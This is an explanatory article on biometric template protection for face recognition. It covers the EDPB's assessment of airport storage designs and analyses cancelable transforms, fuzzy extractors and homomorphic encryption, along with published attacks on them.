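Each application gets a RotationID, a number that selects the projection and rotation used to make its templates. The gym's card and the pharmacy's card would therefore hold different codes for Ana. To replace her template, the operator changes the RotationID, enrols her again and overwrites the old code.

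Ganmati and colleagues measured only accuracy. They argue from the design that the templates are irreversible, unlinkable and revocable, and leave tests of unlinkability to future work. They argue for unlinkability partly on the grounds that the card returns no scores, but that is irrelevant once someone has copied two templates. The rest of the argument depends on the rotations, and they do not say that these must be secret. Someone who knew both rotations could roughly undo the first template's and apply the second's. For idealised data, the result would match the second template in about 79% of its bits if both templates came from the same photograph, compared with 50% for two strangers. Templates from two different photographs of Ana would match less closely, but probably still well above 50%.

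### Four designs for airports

*Opinion 11/2024 on the use of facial recognition* (2024) compares the four storage designs below for face recognition at airport security, bag drop, boarding and lounges. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, issued it at the request of the French regulator. The board checked the designs against the rules on security and data protection by design in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It also checked designs in which the operator stores the data against the GDPR's retention rules. It did not consider border control or whether passengers' consent would be valid.

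| Design (EDPB scenario) | Template | Key | Comparison | Could it comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger's template (1) | On the passenger's phone or on paper | Airport | At the checkpoint, with one template | Yes, with safeguards |
| Passenger's key (2) | In an airport database | Passenger, with a second layer held by the airport | At the checkpoint, with one template | Yes, with safeguards |
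| Airport database (3.1) | In an airport database, typically for 48 hours | Airport | On a central server, with all enrolled passengers expected over several days | No |
| Airline cloud (3.2) | In the cloud, possibly for as long as the customer has an account | Airline or its cloud provider | In the cloud, with up to all the airline's customers | No |

In the two designs that could comply, neither side can read a template without the other. If the passenger keeps the template, her phone can show it as a QR code that only the airport can decrypt. If she keeps the key, the airport stores the encrypted template but can't read it until she presents the key at a checkpoint. She can also make the stored template useless by deleting the key, provided no one else has kept a copy of the key.

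The EDPB rejected the airport database and the airline cloud partly because a breach could expose many people at once, along with their identity details, and they could not change their faces afterwards. Passengers would also depend entirely on the operator's decisions about their data. The EDPB considered the benefit, "a slight increase in convenience and speed of the checks", too small to justify these risks, and airports could get a similar result with either of the other designs or by having staff check documents. Deleting the data after 48 hours did not make the airport database acceptable, partly because an operator can change its retention period. The cloud design added the risk that several companies, possibly including some outside Europe, would have access.

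The designs that passed still require trust in the airport. Its staff or app handles the face at enrolment, and its checkpoint machine has both the template and the key when the passenger is checked. A tampered machine could copy the template of every passenger who used it. The EDPB's safeguards require operators to isolate the machines from outside networks, delete the data once the passenger has passed, and keep no logs of templates. For the design with a central database, the key must also stay in the checkpoint machine and the database must have no internet connection. Passengers cannot verify these measures themselves, so an auditor has to.

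Even a design that passed is lawful only if the operator shows that nothing less intrusive would work as well and offers an alternative to people who refuse. The EDPB says that airports should not introduce face checks where no law requires staff to check passengers' identity documents and staff therefore do not check them.

The designs rejected in the EDPB's opinion differ from the accepted ones in two ways: the operator controls all the keys, and it searches a whole database instead of checking one claimed identity. The EDPB did not assess a system in which Ana taps a card and the gym compares her face with one centrally stored template under the gym's own key. It also did not assess central storage of unlinkable, replaceable templates. Much of its concern about breaches is based on the assumption that people cannot replace biometric data, so such templates might weaken that concern, but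 not the concern about control.

### The case for central storage

Operators have practical reasons for wanting a central database. Staff can use it to identify a customer who has lost her phone or arrived without a card. They can also check whether a new applicant has already enrolled under another name, which they cannot do if each template exists only on its owner's device.

Airports mostly emphasise capacity and fraud. *Biometrics*, a position statement from the airport association ACI Europe, notes that European airports handled an additional 100 million passengers in 2025 and that new terminals take years to build. ACI Europe argues that using a face as a boarding pass would shorten queues and reduce impersonation and the misuse of boarding passes. It adds that the systems are voluntary and that most airports that store the data themselves delete it after the flight departs.

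Not all of these arguments require central storage. Catching someone who uses another person's boarding pass takes only one comparison, which works just as well with a template on a phone. The speed argument is better, because people who only have to look at a camera don't need to take anything out. But ACI Europe does not give the relevant figure, which is the time saved compared with showing a QR code. It also says that such systems can fully comply with the GDPR and blames inconsistent national interpretations for holding them back. But the EDPB considered deletion after departure when it assessed the airport database design, and found it insufficient.

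Spain's data protection regulator has since fined the airport operator Aena over a centralised face recognition system. Majorca Daily Bulletin's *Data Protection Agency fines Spain airport authority €10 million* (2025) reports a fine of €10,043,002 for using face recognition without a valid assessment of whether this was necessary and proportionate. The regulator also ordered Aena to suspend the system and pointed to the risks of central storage, according to Biometric Update's *Spanish airport operator Aena fined $11M over biometric boarding program*. Aena appealed and said that no data had leaked, but the fine was for the inadequate assessment and did not depend on a breach.

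IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reported on airline trials in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region in which passengers kept a digital identity in a phone wallet and used biometrics to confirm it. IATA concluded that international travel without repeated paper document checks is already achievable. This is some evidence that convenience doesn't require a central database, although the association has an interest in promoting the technology.

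EU lawmakers may make phone storage easier to justify. The European Commission has proposed a new exception to the GDPR's general ban on processing biometric data. It would allow verification, but not identification, where "the biometric data or the means needed for the verification" are under the person's sole control (quoted in Tsuiman, 2025, *Changes to GDPR Article 9*). This seems to fit both designs the EDPB accepted, since the passenger keeps either the template or the key. The EDPB and the EDPS, the data protection regulator for the EU's own institutions, welcomed the idea in a joint opinion (2026).

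The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) describes the proposal as also covering data that the operator stores in "a state-of-the-art encrypted form". If the operator also holds the key, however, the means of verification are not under the person's sole control, no matter how well the database is encrypted. IATA's *New Travel Industry Coalition Calls for EU Digital Omnibus* (2026) shows that the travel industry was still lobbying over the wider package of changes in October 2026. According to *Neue Flughafen-Biometrie-Allianz warnt vor zu strengen EU-Vorschriften*, the coalition's founders, who include ACI Europe and the technology suppliers Amadeus, Idemia and Sita, want more room for voluntary biometrics.

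## Protecting templates with a secret transform

An operator can avoid storing embeddings by scrambling each one in a way that still allows comparison. At enrolment, the software uses a key to transform Ana's embedding, stores the result as her template and deletes the embedding. At the door, it applies the same transform to her fresh embedding and compares the result with the template. Engineers call these methods cancelable biometrics because the operator can cancel a stolen template and enrol Ana again with a new key. If the gym and the pharmacy use different keys, their templates of her should not match.

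Encryption protects a template only while the key stays secret. Designers of transforms hope to produce templates that nobody can turn back into the embedding even with the key, but this has proved hard.

### From the first proposal to BioHashing

Kaur and Khanna (2017), in *Non-invertible Biometric Encryption to Generate Cancelable Biometric Templates*, credit the idea to Ratha, Connell and Bolle (2001), who published it in the *IBM Systems Journal*. The three wanted a way to replace a stolen biometric. *Generating cancelable fingerprint templates*, a follow-up from IBM and MIT, adds the concern that people could be tracked across applications.

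BioHashing dates from 2004 and became one of the best-known schemes. Researchers have applied it to fingerprints, faces and irises, according to *A Cryptanalysis of Two Cancelable Biometric Schemes based on Index-of-Max Hashing* (2019). The key is a random number, often kept on a card or other token. The software uses this key to generate random directions at right angles to each other, projects the embedding onto each one, and keeps only the sign of each result as a bit, much like the smart-card prototype in the previous section. *Privacy-preserving Multi-biometric Indexing based on Frequent Binary Patterns* (2023) used 512 such bits per template.

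Suppose the gym's key gives the directions (2, 2, 1)/3, (−2, 1, 2)/3 and (1, −2, 2)/3. Ana's enrolled embedding a = (0.6, 0.8, 0) gives 0.93, −0.13 and −0.33, so her code is 100. Her embedding at the door, b = (0.8, 0.6, 0), also gives 100. The stranger's c = (0, 0.6, 0.8) gives 111, which differs from Ana's code in two bits.

Keeping only the signs makes it impossible to recover the embedding exactly, but a thief with the key can approximate it by adding the directions whose bit is 1 and subtracting the others. For the code 100, this gives (1, 1, −1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.81 with a, above the gym's threshold of 0.7. Larger templates are no safer, since with 512 numbers and 512 bits the sum typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.80 with the real embedding.

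Later schemes were designed to hide more. One version of Index-of-Max hashing, from *Ranking Based Locality Sensitive Hashing Enabled Cancelable Biometrics* (2017), multiplies the embedding by several random directions at a time and stores only which one gave the largest result. The scheme's designers claimed that Index-of-Max hashing resists inversion and linking even if the thief has the token. *A Cryptanalysis of Two Cancelable Biometric Schemes based on Index-of-Max Hashing* presents several attacks for that case.

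### PolyProtect's polynomial

PolyProtect is a more recent scheme, which Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel (2021), in *Towards Protecting Face Embeddings in Mobile Face Verification Scenarios*, designed for uses such as unlocking a phone. It takes five consecutive numbers of the embedding, v₁ to v₅, and turns them into one:

p = c₁v₁^e₁ + c₂v₂^e₂ + c₃v₃^e₃ + c₄v₄^e₄ + c₅v₅^e₅

The coefficients C = (c₁, …, c₅) are different non-zero whole numbers between −50 and 50. The exponents E = (e₁, …, e₅) are the numbers 1 to 5 in random order. Together, C and E are the person's key. The software applies the same polynomial to each successive set of five values in the embedding. The comparator then scores the resulting lists by cosine similarity.

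Suppose five entries of Ana's embedding are (0.10, −0.05, 0.08, 0.02, −0.04). The gym's key is C = (12, −7, 30, 5, −21) with E = (2, 1, 3, 5, 4), and the pharmacy's is C = (−30, 14, 9, −44, 3) with E = (1, 4, 2, 3, 5).

| Entry | Gym's term | Value | Pharmacy's term | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 12 × 0.10² | 0.12000 | −30 × 0.10 | −3.00000 |
| −0.05 | −7 × (−0.05) | 0.35000 | 14 × (−0.05)⁴ | 0.00009 |
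| 0.08 | 30 × 0.08³ | 0.01536 | 9 × 0.08² | 0.05760 |
| 0.02 | 5 × 0.02⁵ | 0.00000 | −44 × 0.02³ | −0.00035 |
| −0.04 | −21 × (−0.04)⁴ | −0.00005 | 3 × (−0.04)⁵ | 0.00000 |
| **Sum** | | **0.485** | | **−2.943** |

In both columns the term with exponent 1 dominates, although the two results look unrelated. If an embedding of 512 numbers has length 1, a typical entry is about 0.04 in size. Squaring makes it about 23 times smaller, and higher powers almost vanish. So each output is usually close to one entry of the embedding multiplied by a constant, and multiplying the whole list by the same constant doesn't change cosine similarity.

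The operator also chooses the overlap, the number of entries that each set of five shares with the previous one. An embedding of 512 numbers becomes 103 values at overlap 0 (with zeros filling up the last set), 128 at overlap 1, 170 at overlap 2, 255 at overlap 3 and 508 at overlap 4, where each set starts one place after the previous one. More overlap keeps more information, which helps recognition but also helps an attacker. At overlap 4, a template made with a typical random key is close to a copy of the embedding multiplied by a constant.

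The transform always has fewer outputs than inputs, so infinitely many embeddings fit any template. Using five terms adds another obstacle, because no general formula solves polynomials of degree five or higher. These arguments rule out an exact solution, but a thief only needs an embedding close enough to Ana's to match it.

### The first evaluation, in 2021

Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel tested PolyProtect on phone and laptop recordings from a dataset of 152 people, using two networks that produce 128-number embeddings. At an FMR of 0.1%, the system with the first network accepted 99.62% of true matches without protection. With PolyProtect, it accepted 96.70% at overlap 0, 99.59% at overlap 2 and 99.87% at overlap 4.

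To test irreversibility, they assumed an attacker who knew everything but the embedding itself, including C, E and the typical range of each entry. A standard numerical solver started from up to 100 random guesses and searched for an embedding that would produce the stolen template. They counted the attack as successful if the result would match the real embedding in an unprotected system. At an FMR of 0.1%, the attack never succeeded at overlaps 0 and 1, but it succeeded for 1% of templates at overlap 2, 15% at overlap 3 and about 95% at overlap 4. They therefore recommended overlap 2 in general.

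An attacker succeeded more often with several templates of one embedding, each made with a different key. At overlap 3, four or five templates were enough for a success rate of roughly 90%. A real attacker would find this harder, since each enrolment normally uses a new photograph.

Templates made with different random keys were mostly unlinkable, with a D_sys between 0.09 and 0.16, where 0 means fully unlinkable. Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel lowered D_sys to 0.04 or less by rejecting any new key whose results were too similar to those of the person's earlier keys, or too close to their exact opposite. This check requires the earlier keys. An operator can run it when replacing its own template, but the gym would need the pharmacy's key for Ana to check its own key against it.

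### Why random keys are not enough

*A Deeper Dive into the Irreversibility of PolyProtect* (Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel, May 2026) showed that the first evaluation had been too optimistic. The 2021 solver was designed to reproduce the template's exact values. The new paper replaced it with one that matches only the template's direction, because cosine similarity measures only direction. The evaluation used two newer networks with 512-number embeddings, iResNet100 and EdgeFace, and three face datasets.

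With random keys, the new solver succeeded for 69% to 96% of templates at overlap 0 and 98% to 100% at overlap 3, at an FMR of 0.1%. This attacker was unrealistically well informed, because the solver's starting guesses came from the statistics of the embeddings under attack. But exponent 1 dominates, which suggests that even a crude attack could work. At overlap 0, a thief with the key can estimate about 103 of the 512 entries, up to a common constant. If they set the rest to zero, the resulting list has a cosine of about √(103/512) = 0.45 with the real embedding, whereas unrelated lists of this length usually have a cosine close to 0.

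The remedy that Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues propose is to test each key before using it:

1. Generate a random key and use it to protect the person's embedding.
2. Attack the protected template with the new solver.
3. If the recovered embedding would match the real one even at a very loose threshold, where the system would accept 20% of strangers, discard the key and start again.

The next table compares random and selected keys for iResNet100 at overlap 3 and an FMR of 0.1%.

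| Collection | Successful inversions, random → selected | True matches missed, random → selected | D_sys, random → selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-PIE (337 people, controlled conditions) | 98.3% → 0.5% | 0.1% → 1.4% | 0.21 → 0.23 |
| SOTERIA (70 people, phone cameras) | 99.6% → 0.9% | 0.3% → 0.9% | 0.21 → 0.23 |
| iCarB-Face (197 people, infrared camera in a car) | 99.2% → 0.4% | 1.1% → 5.8% | 0.19 → 0.26 |

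Selection stops nearly all of these inversions but makes the system less accurate. In the car, the system wrongly rejected about one true match in 17 instead of one in 90. At an FMR of 0.01%, the limit that NIST sets, it missed 10.4% of true matches. Selected keys at lower overlaps reduce accuracy further and aren't clearly safer, so Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues now recommend overlap 3. At overlap 4, the search could not find a suitable key for everyone.

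Good keys are rare. At overlap 3, the search for iResNet100 rejected an average of 442 keys per person and took about 30 minutes. A looser test, which discards a key only if the inversion passes at an FMR of 5%, cut the time to 13 minutes. The gym can prepare keys in advance so that Ana doesn't have to wait. In their October 2026 follow-up, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues showed that keys selected on lists of random numbers also protect real faces.

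The surviving keys are probably those with a small coefficient on the exponent-1 term, which gives the other terms more influence. That would explain why they are rare and why accuracy suffers, since higher powers exaggerate the differences between two captures of one face. The same effect reduces accuracy if an operator forgets to scale embeddings before applying PolyProtect. Unscaled iResNet100 entries run from about −4 to 4, and 4⁵ is 1,024. With random keys at overlap 3, the system missed 24.2% of true matches on Multi-PIE without scaling and 0.1% with it.

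A selected key has passed a test against one solver, but a better attack might still succeed. The 2021 templates also seemed safe until someone changed what the solver was set to find.

The linkability scores hardly changed, and the polynomial suggests why they were about 0.2 to begin with. With five positions available, two random keys have a one-in-five chance of putting exponent 1 in the same one. When they do, both templates contain roughly the same entries of the embedding, so a comparison will show them as very similar, or as very dissimilar if the coefficients have opposite signs. A determined attacker might link more templates than these scores imply. At overlap 3 or 4, many templates with exponent 1 in different positions would line up if the attacker shifted one of them by a place or two, which an ordinary comparison does not do.

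### SlerpFace: rotation and deletion

*SlerpFace* (Zhong, Mi and colleagues, 2024) presents a transform for systems in which the server sends both the protected templates and their keys to other devices. The key is a list of random numbers. The transform treats the embedding and the key as points on a sphere and moves the embedding nine tenths of the way along the arc towards the key. Image generators that turn embeddings into faces then process the result as if it were random noise.

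For example, the template a = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the key k = (0, 0, 1) are 90° apart. The transform moves the template along the arc toward the key until they are 9° apart, which gives the protected template 0.156a + 0.988k = (0.094, 0.125, 0.988). As Zhong and colleagues themselves point out, anyone who has the key can undo this by extending the arc from the key to the protected template to ten times its length.

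The method divides the template into 49 groups of 16 numbers, rotates each group separately, and sets about half of the numbers to zero. Training the network to form groups that work well together, and setting fewer numbers to zero in the more useful groups, raised accuracy from 87.13% to 92.79% on a test with large differences in pose.

Zhong and colleagues estimate that a thief with the key would need about 3.6⁴⁹, or 10²⁷, runs of a solver to recover a whole template. This probably overstates the protection, because deleting a number hides only that number. For each number that remains, the thief can subtract the key's contribution and rescale, using 90° as a guess for the original angle. This should roughly recover the remaining half, and half the entries of an embedding typically have a cosine of about 0.7 with the whole.

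The results against image generators are better. Zhong and colleagues compared SlerpFace with PolyProtect and with the scheme from *MLP-Hash* (2022), a relative of BioHashing that passes the embedding through a small neural network with random weights and reduces the output to bits. For each scheme, they trained a generator to reconstruct faces from protected templates and counted how many reconstructions would be accepted at an FMR of 0.1%.

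| Scheme | Accuracy, everyday photographs | Accuracy, large pose differences | Time per match | Reconstructions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.73% | 98.00% | not given | 98.83% |
| MLP-Hash | 98.82% | 91.40% | 131.76 ms | 27.55% |
| PolyProtect | 99.30% | 94.00% | 1.88 ms | 73.83% |
| SlerpFace | 99.42% | 92.79% | 0.17 ms | 0.10% |

A later attack recovered more from SlerpFace templates. Han, Li and Denzler (2026), in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, trained a small network to translate protected templates into embeddings that an existing face generator can use. They submitted the generated faces to four recognition systems, each set to an FMR of 1%. One system accepted the faces from SlerpFace templates 79% of the time, and the other three accepted them 8% to 15% of the time. For PolyProtect at overlap 4, its weakest setting, the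 figures were 50% and 6% to 15%. The low figures may mean little, since unprotected embeddings fed into the generator without translation gave 4% to 11%.

MLP-Hash did worst here, with 55% to 82%, although it had done better than PolyProtect in the other study. Han and colleagues used one MLP-Hash key for everyone but a separate PolyProtect key for each person, so their attack had only one MLP-Hash transform to learn. Rankings of these schemes depend heavily on such choices.

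### A transform learned by a neural network

The transforms described so far are formulas that people wrote, but developers can also train a neural network to protect templates. In some early versions, they gave each person a random code and trained the network to output that code from images of the person's face. Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel point out that developers had to retrain such a network whenever they added a person or replaced a template.

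*BioDeepHash* (2024) can replace a template without retraining the network because the part that changes is outside it. The network turns different captures of one face into the same string of bits. The software then flips the bits wherever a second string, which belongs to the application, has a 1, and stores a cryptographic hash of the result. If Ana's code is 1011 and the gym's string is 0110, the gym hashes 1101. The pharmacy, with the string 1100, hashes 0111, and the two hashes look unrelated. To replace a template, the operator changes the application's string.

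A hash matches only if every bit is right, so the network has to remove all the variation between captures that PolyProtect's comparator would tolerate. The string also adds little protection once a thief has it. The thief can run Ana's portrait through the network, flip the bits, hash the result and look for it in both databases. Worse, anyone who learns the code 1011 can compute all her future templates from the strings, so giving her a new string would not stop them.

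Learned transforms are harder to assess than formulas. Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel warn that an attacker with a copy of the network might find information about the face in its inner layers. Their survey of the field lists 14 learned methods, and the developers of only three had tested unlinkability by experiment.

### When the key is stolen too

A thief who gets both the templates and the keys can recover approximate embeddings if the transform is weak. A strong transform prevents this, but the thief can still test photographs against each template. Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel recommend encrypting the keys or keeping them on a separate token, such as a card that Ana carries.

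Keeping a PolyProtect key secret gives limited protection, because there are only about 1.1 trillion possible keys (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96 choices of coefficients times 120 orders of exponents), very few by the standards of modern encryption. A thief with a template and a photograph of the person it might belong to could try them all.

Personal keys also make searching slow. If Ana arrives without a card, the gym has to transform her embedding with each member's key in turn. At the speeds in the table, a search of 10,000 members would take about 19 seconds with PolyProtect and 1.7 seconds with SlerpFace.

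#### How secret keys flatter accuracy

A scheme that ignored the face and checked only a random key on each member's card would look like perfect face recognition in a test where everyone used their own card. It would never confuse two people or reject a member, but anyone who found a member's card could get in. Real schemes combine the face with the key, and a test where everyone uses their own secret key cannot show how much of the accuracy comes from each.

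PolyProtect sometimes appears to be more accurate than unprotected embeddings. In the 2021 test it accepted 99.87% of true matches at overlap 4, compared with 99.62% without protection, even though its templates were shorter. Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel attribute the gain to the personal keys, which push different people's templates further apart. When they let every impostor use the target's key, the share of true matches accepted at overlap 3 fell from 99.78% to about 98% with one network and 97% with the other.

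In what researchers call the stolen-token test, the impostor's face is combined with the genuine user's key. *Privacy-preserving Multi-biometric Indexing based on Frequent Binary Patterns* does this for each comparison between different people. *Ranking Based Locality Sensitive Hashing Enabled Cancelable Biometrics* achieves the same effect by giving everyone the same key.

The stolen-token test often matches normal use, even when nothing has been stolen. If Ana's key is on her card, an impostor without the card has the wrong key, and the better accuracy figures apply. But if the gym's server looks up the key from a membership number, it will apply Ana's key to anyone who claims to be her. A system that searches all its members applies every member's key to each visitor. An operator of either kind of system should set its threshold from the stolen-token results, or it will let in more strangers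 than it expects. The accuracy figures for selected PolyProtect keys come from tests with personal keys, so an operator that keeps the keys on its own server would need to measure accuracy again.

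## Protecting templates with error correction or encryption

A template made with a secret transform still has to resemble the next capture of the same face, and a thief can exploit that resemblance. Cryptographers have two ways to avoid storing anything that resembles the embedding. A system can correct the noise in each capture so that it gets exactly the same bits every time, then store only a hash of them. Or it can store an encrypted embedding and compute the similarity score without decrypting it.

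### Making a hash work on a noisy face

An ordinary password hash fails on faces because two captures of the same face always differ. Fuzzy commitment, which Ari Juels and Martin Wattenberg proposed in 1999, instead hashes a random key and uses the face to hide that key. The toy scheme with multiples of ten did this for a single number. For longer templates, designers use an error-correcting code, which adds enough redundancy to a message that the reader can repair some errors. The simplest is the repetition code, which writes every bit three times so that the reader can take the majority.

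Suppose the gym reduces Ana's embedding to nine bits and picks the random key 101. It combines two strings with XOR, which writes 1 where their bits differ and 0 where they agree.

| Step | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's bits at enrolment | 101 | 110 | 010 |
| Key 101, each bit written three times | 111 | 000 | 111 |
| XOR of the two rows above: the helper data | 010 | 110 | 101 |
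| Ana's bits the next morning | 100 | 110 | 011 |
| XOR of those bits with the helper data | 110 | 000 | 110 |
| Majority in each group | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The gym stores the helper data and a hash of the key, and deletes everything else. Two of Ana's nine bits have changed by the next morning, but the majorities still give 101, so the hash matches and the door opens. A stranger with the bits 011 001 110 gets the key 011, so the hash doesn't match and the door stays closed.

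Fuzzy extractors, which Dodis, Ostrovsky, Reyzin and Smith set out in a 2008 paper, generalise this idea. One function takes an embedding and outputs a secret key and some public helper data. Another takes the helper data and any embedding close enough to the original, and outputs the same key. By definition, the helper data must reveal almost nothing about the key.

### What the helper data gives away

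A scheme that meets the definition protects the key, but its helper data can still reveal a lot about the face. In the toy scheme, each group of helper data is either Ana's own three bits or their exact opposite. Anyone who reads it can narrow her nine bits from 512 possibilities to eight, which gives them six bits of information about her face. They can also quickly recover the three-bit key from its hash. A longer key makes the hash harder to reverse, but for a template of fixed length, a code that tolerates more noise allows only a shorter key and leaks more about the face.

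Helper data can also link a person's records. Suppose the pharmacy enrols Ana with the same code but a different key, and someone XORs its helper data with the gym's. The keys contribute only 000 or 111 to each group, so a group is uniform whenever Ana's bits changed in none or all of its three places. If each bit has a 15% chance of changing between photographs, about 62% of the groups will be uniform, compared with 25% for two different people with random bits. With 100 groups, the difference is easy to detect without breaking a hash.

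A false match does more damage here than in an ordinary system. If a stranger's face produces the key 101, a thief can encode it as 111 000 111, XOR that with the helper data and get Ana's enrolled bits exactly. The stolen table contains everything needed for the comparison, so such a scheme can't resist more guesses than its false match rate (FMR) allows, however long the key is.

### The PIPE attack

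In *Model Inversion Attacks Meet Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors*, Prabhakar, Xu and Saxena (2025) attacked Facial-FE, a fuzzy extractor that works directly on the embedding's numbers. Facial-FE uses a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, instead of a repetition code. It stores the difference between the embedding and the nearest grid point, along with a hash.

In Facial-FE, the embedding alone determines the grid point, so no random key hides the embedding. On a grid of multiples of ten, for example, the nearest grid point to an entry of 3.2 is 0, so the stored difference is −3.2, which is the entry with its sign flipped. This happens often in practice, because the operator has to shrink the embedding relative to the grid to tolerate enough noise, and the nearest point then typically has more than 194 zeros among its 512 entries. Even with the embedding shrunk, the settings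 allowed the scheme to reject up to 70% of genuine attempts.

The attack, PIPE, assumes that the thief has everything the operator stores permanently. The thief can also query the recognition network and has a public collection of face photographs. It has two steps:

1. Compute a rough stand-in for the embedding from the stolen data. For Facial-FE, this is simply the stored difference.
2. Feed the stand-in to a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step. Prabhakar and colleagues trained theirs in about ten hours on photographs of 9,177 people.

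They then attacked the templates of 1,000 other people from each of three photograph collections. An attack succeeded if the network accepted the reconstructed face as the person in the original photograph. They ran the same attack on random projection, which multiplies the embedding by a random matrix and keeps 128 numbers. This is much like BioHashing without the reduction to bits.

| Recognition network | Facial-FE | Random projection, matrix stolen | Random projection, matrix secret | Random guessing |
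|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 99.5–100% | 99.1–99.5% | 0.5–0.9% | 1.0–1.3% |
| ArcFace | 89–96.2% | 47.1–64.1% | 1.4–7.0% | 1.5–8.2% |

The thresholds were loose, accepting 0.8% of strangers for FaceNet and 7.4% for ArcFace. Fewer reconstructions would pass at a threshold that accepted only one stranger in 10,000, as NIST asks. But random guessing was tested at the same loose thresholds and still did far worse.

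PIPE succeeded against 99.4% of the FaceNet templates protected by random projection, while an older attack designed for unprotected embeddings succeeded against only 0.2%. A vendor who tested with only the older attack could have reported excellent protection, so evaluations need to use an attacker who knows the scheme and adapts to it.

#### The proposed repair

Prabhakar and colleagues proposed a replacement, L2FE-Hash, that brings back the random key. The software shortens the embedding to a list x of 180 whole numbers, then draws a random matrix A with 180 rows and 60 columns and a secret list b of 60 numbers. It stores A, Ab + x and a hash of b. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 130,003. At the door, the software subtracts the fresh list x′, which leaves Ab plus the small difference x − x′. A lattice algorithm removes the difference and recovers b, which the software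 checks against the stored hash.

PIPE did no better than guessing against this scheme, with success rates of 0.4% to 7.0%. The scheme also has a security proof, but it assumes that embeddings are spread evenly over a set of small, separate balls, and nobody knows whether real faces satisfy this. Prabhakar and colleagues could not calculate how unpredictable real embeddings are, so they chose the parameters for accuracy and speed.

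A more basic problem is that the scheme accepts some strangers. In a test on 100 matching and 100 non-matching pairs, it accepted 65% of the matching pairs with FaceNet and 60% with ArcFace, and it accepted 4% and 26% of the non-matching pairs. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote over several captures at the door, but a thief with the stored data needs only one success. If any stranger's face yields b, the thief can subtract Ab from the stored sum and read off x. At those rates, this would take about 25 strangers' photographs with FaceNet and about four with ArcFace.

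In a 2026 revision of their paper, Prabhakar and colleagues show that enrolling the same image twice also lets an attacker break a scheme of the same design. Say the gym and the pharmacy both enrol Ana from her passport photograph. Subtracting one stored sum from the other cancels x and leaves 180 equations with 120 unknowns, 60 from each secret list, which ordinary algebra can solve. Two different photographs would leave small errors in the equations, so this method would fail. The revision replaces L2FE-Hash with Snapper-FE, which withstood all the inversion attacks the researchers tried and does not require retraining the recognition network.

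### Training networks to repeat themselves exactly

Developers can also train networks to remove the noise, as BioDeepHash does with a single network. *From Classification to Consistent Templates* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses 12 to 20 networks, each a classifier that only has to pick the right enrolled person by number. Each network has its own random numbering.

In a gym with four members, Ana might be number 3 in one network, 1 in the next and 4 in the last. Counted from zero and written in binary, these numbers become 10, 00 and 11, so her code is 100011. As in BioDeepHash, the software then XORs the code with the application's string and stores a hash of the result, without keeping any helper data derived from her face.

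With 100 people and 12 classifiers, one version accepted 94.4% of true matches at a false match rate (FMR) of about one in 100,000. With 300 people and 20 classifiers, it accepted 90.5%. The impostors were other enrolled people, so these figures don't show how often it would accept an outsider.

The design suits a group that rarely changes, because the classifiers cover a fixed set of people and the gym would have to retrain all of them when someone joined. The classifiers are also sensitive, because the last layer of each typically contains one list of weights per person, pointing in roughly the same direction as that person's embeddings. Anyone who copies the classifiers may therefore get something close to an unprotected template of every member. Song and colleagues treat attacks on the classifiers separately from theft of the stored records. But even when considering only stolen records,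 they assume that the thief knows the trained networks, and such a thief could still test Ana's portrait against the stored hashes.

### Computing a score on encrypted numbers

Error correction appeals to designers because it needs no long-term secret. Prabhakar and colleagues reject encryption because the operator has to keep the key somewhere, and a thief who takes everything will take the key too. But if the operator can keep the key on another machine, a thief who has only the encrypted table can't test any faces against it.

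The Paillier cryptosystem is a simple form of homomorphic encryption, and a small example shows how it computes a score from encrypted templates. In this example, the public key is 15 and the secret is its factors, 3 and 5. To encrypt a whole number m, we pick a random number r that shares no factor with 15, compute (1 + 15m) × r¹⁵, and keep the remainder after dividing by 225.

Suppose Ana's template is (2, 1). With r = 2, the 2 becomes 158, and with r = 7, the 1 becomes 88. The gym's server stores only 158 and 88. The next morning the camera gives (3, 4), which should score 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10.

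In this system, multiplying two encrypted numbers adds their contents, and raising an encrypted number to a power multiplies its content by the exponent. The server therefore computes 158³ × 88⁴ and divides by 225. The remainder, 182, is the encrypted score, which the server cannot read. A second server knows the factors 3 and 5 and derives the exponent 4 from them. It divides 182⁴ by 225, which leaves 151, and computes (151 − 1)/15 = 10. It then multiplies this by 4 and takes the remainder after division by 15, which gives the score, 10.

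The number 15 is easy to factor, so real systems use keys of 2,048 bits or more. Real embeddings contain fractions, so the software first scales them up to whole numbers. Ana's template a = (0.6, 0.8, 0) would become (6, 8, 0), and comparing it with b would give 96, which represents 0.96.

### Searching a million encrypted templates

This arithmetic used to be too slow for large databases. *IDFace* speeds it up by simplifying the embeddings. The software finds the 341 of the 512 entries with the largest absolute values, replaces the positive ones with 1 and the negative ones with −1, and sets the rest to zero. With two entries kept, for example, (0.3, −0.1, −0.6, 0.2) becomes (1, 0, −1, 0). Comparing the simplified embeddings takes only additions and subtractions, which are much faster than multiplications on encrypted data.

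The system also packs several people's scores into one encrypted number. For example, if no score can exceed 999, the scores 212 and 45 fit into the number 45,212, and one addition updates both. With CKKS, the faster of its two encryption schemes, it handles up to 32,768 people at once.

An operator can speed up the search further by keeping fewer entries of the fresh embedding. The next table shows the time needed to search a million templates on a desktop processor and the accuracy on a difficult public photo dataset.

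| System | Search time | Storage | True matches accepted at an FMR of 0.1% | Enrolled people found when 1% of searches for outsiders give a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 0.063 s | 2 GB | 98.39% | 96.42% |
| *IDFace*, 341 entries | 0.753 s | 6.6 GB | 98.27% | 95.95% |
| *IDFace*, 127 entries | 0.232 s | 4.7 GB | 98.14% | 95.72% |
| *IDFace*, 63 entries | 0.126 s | 4.1 GB | 97.78% | 95.19% |

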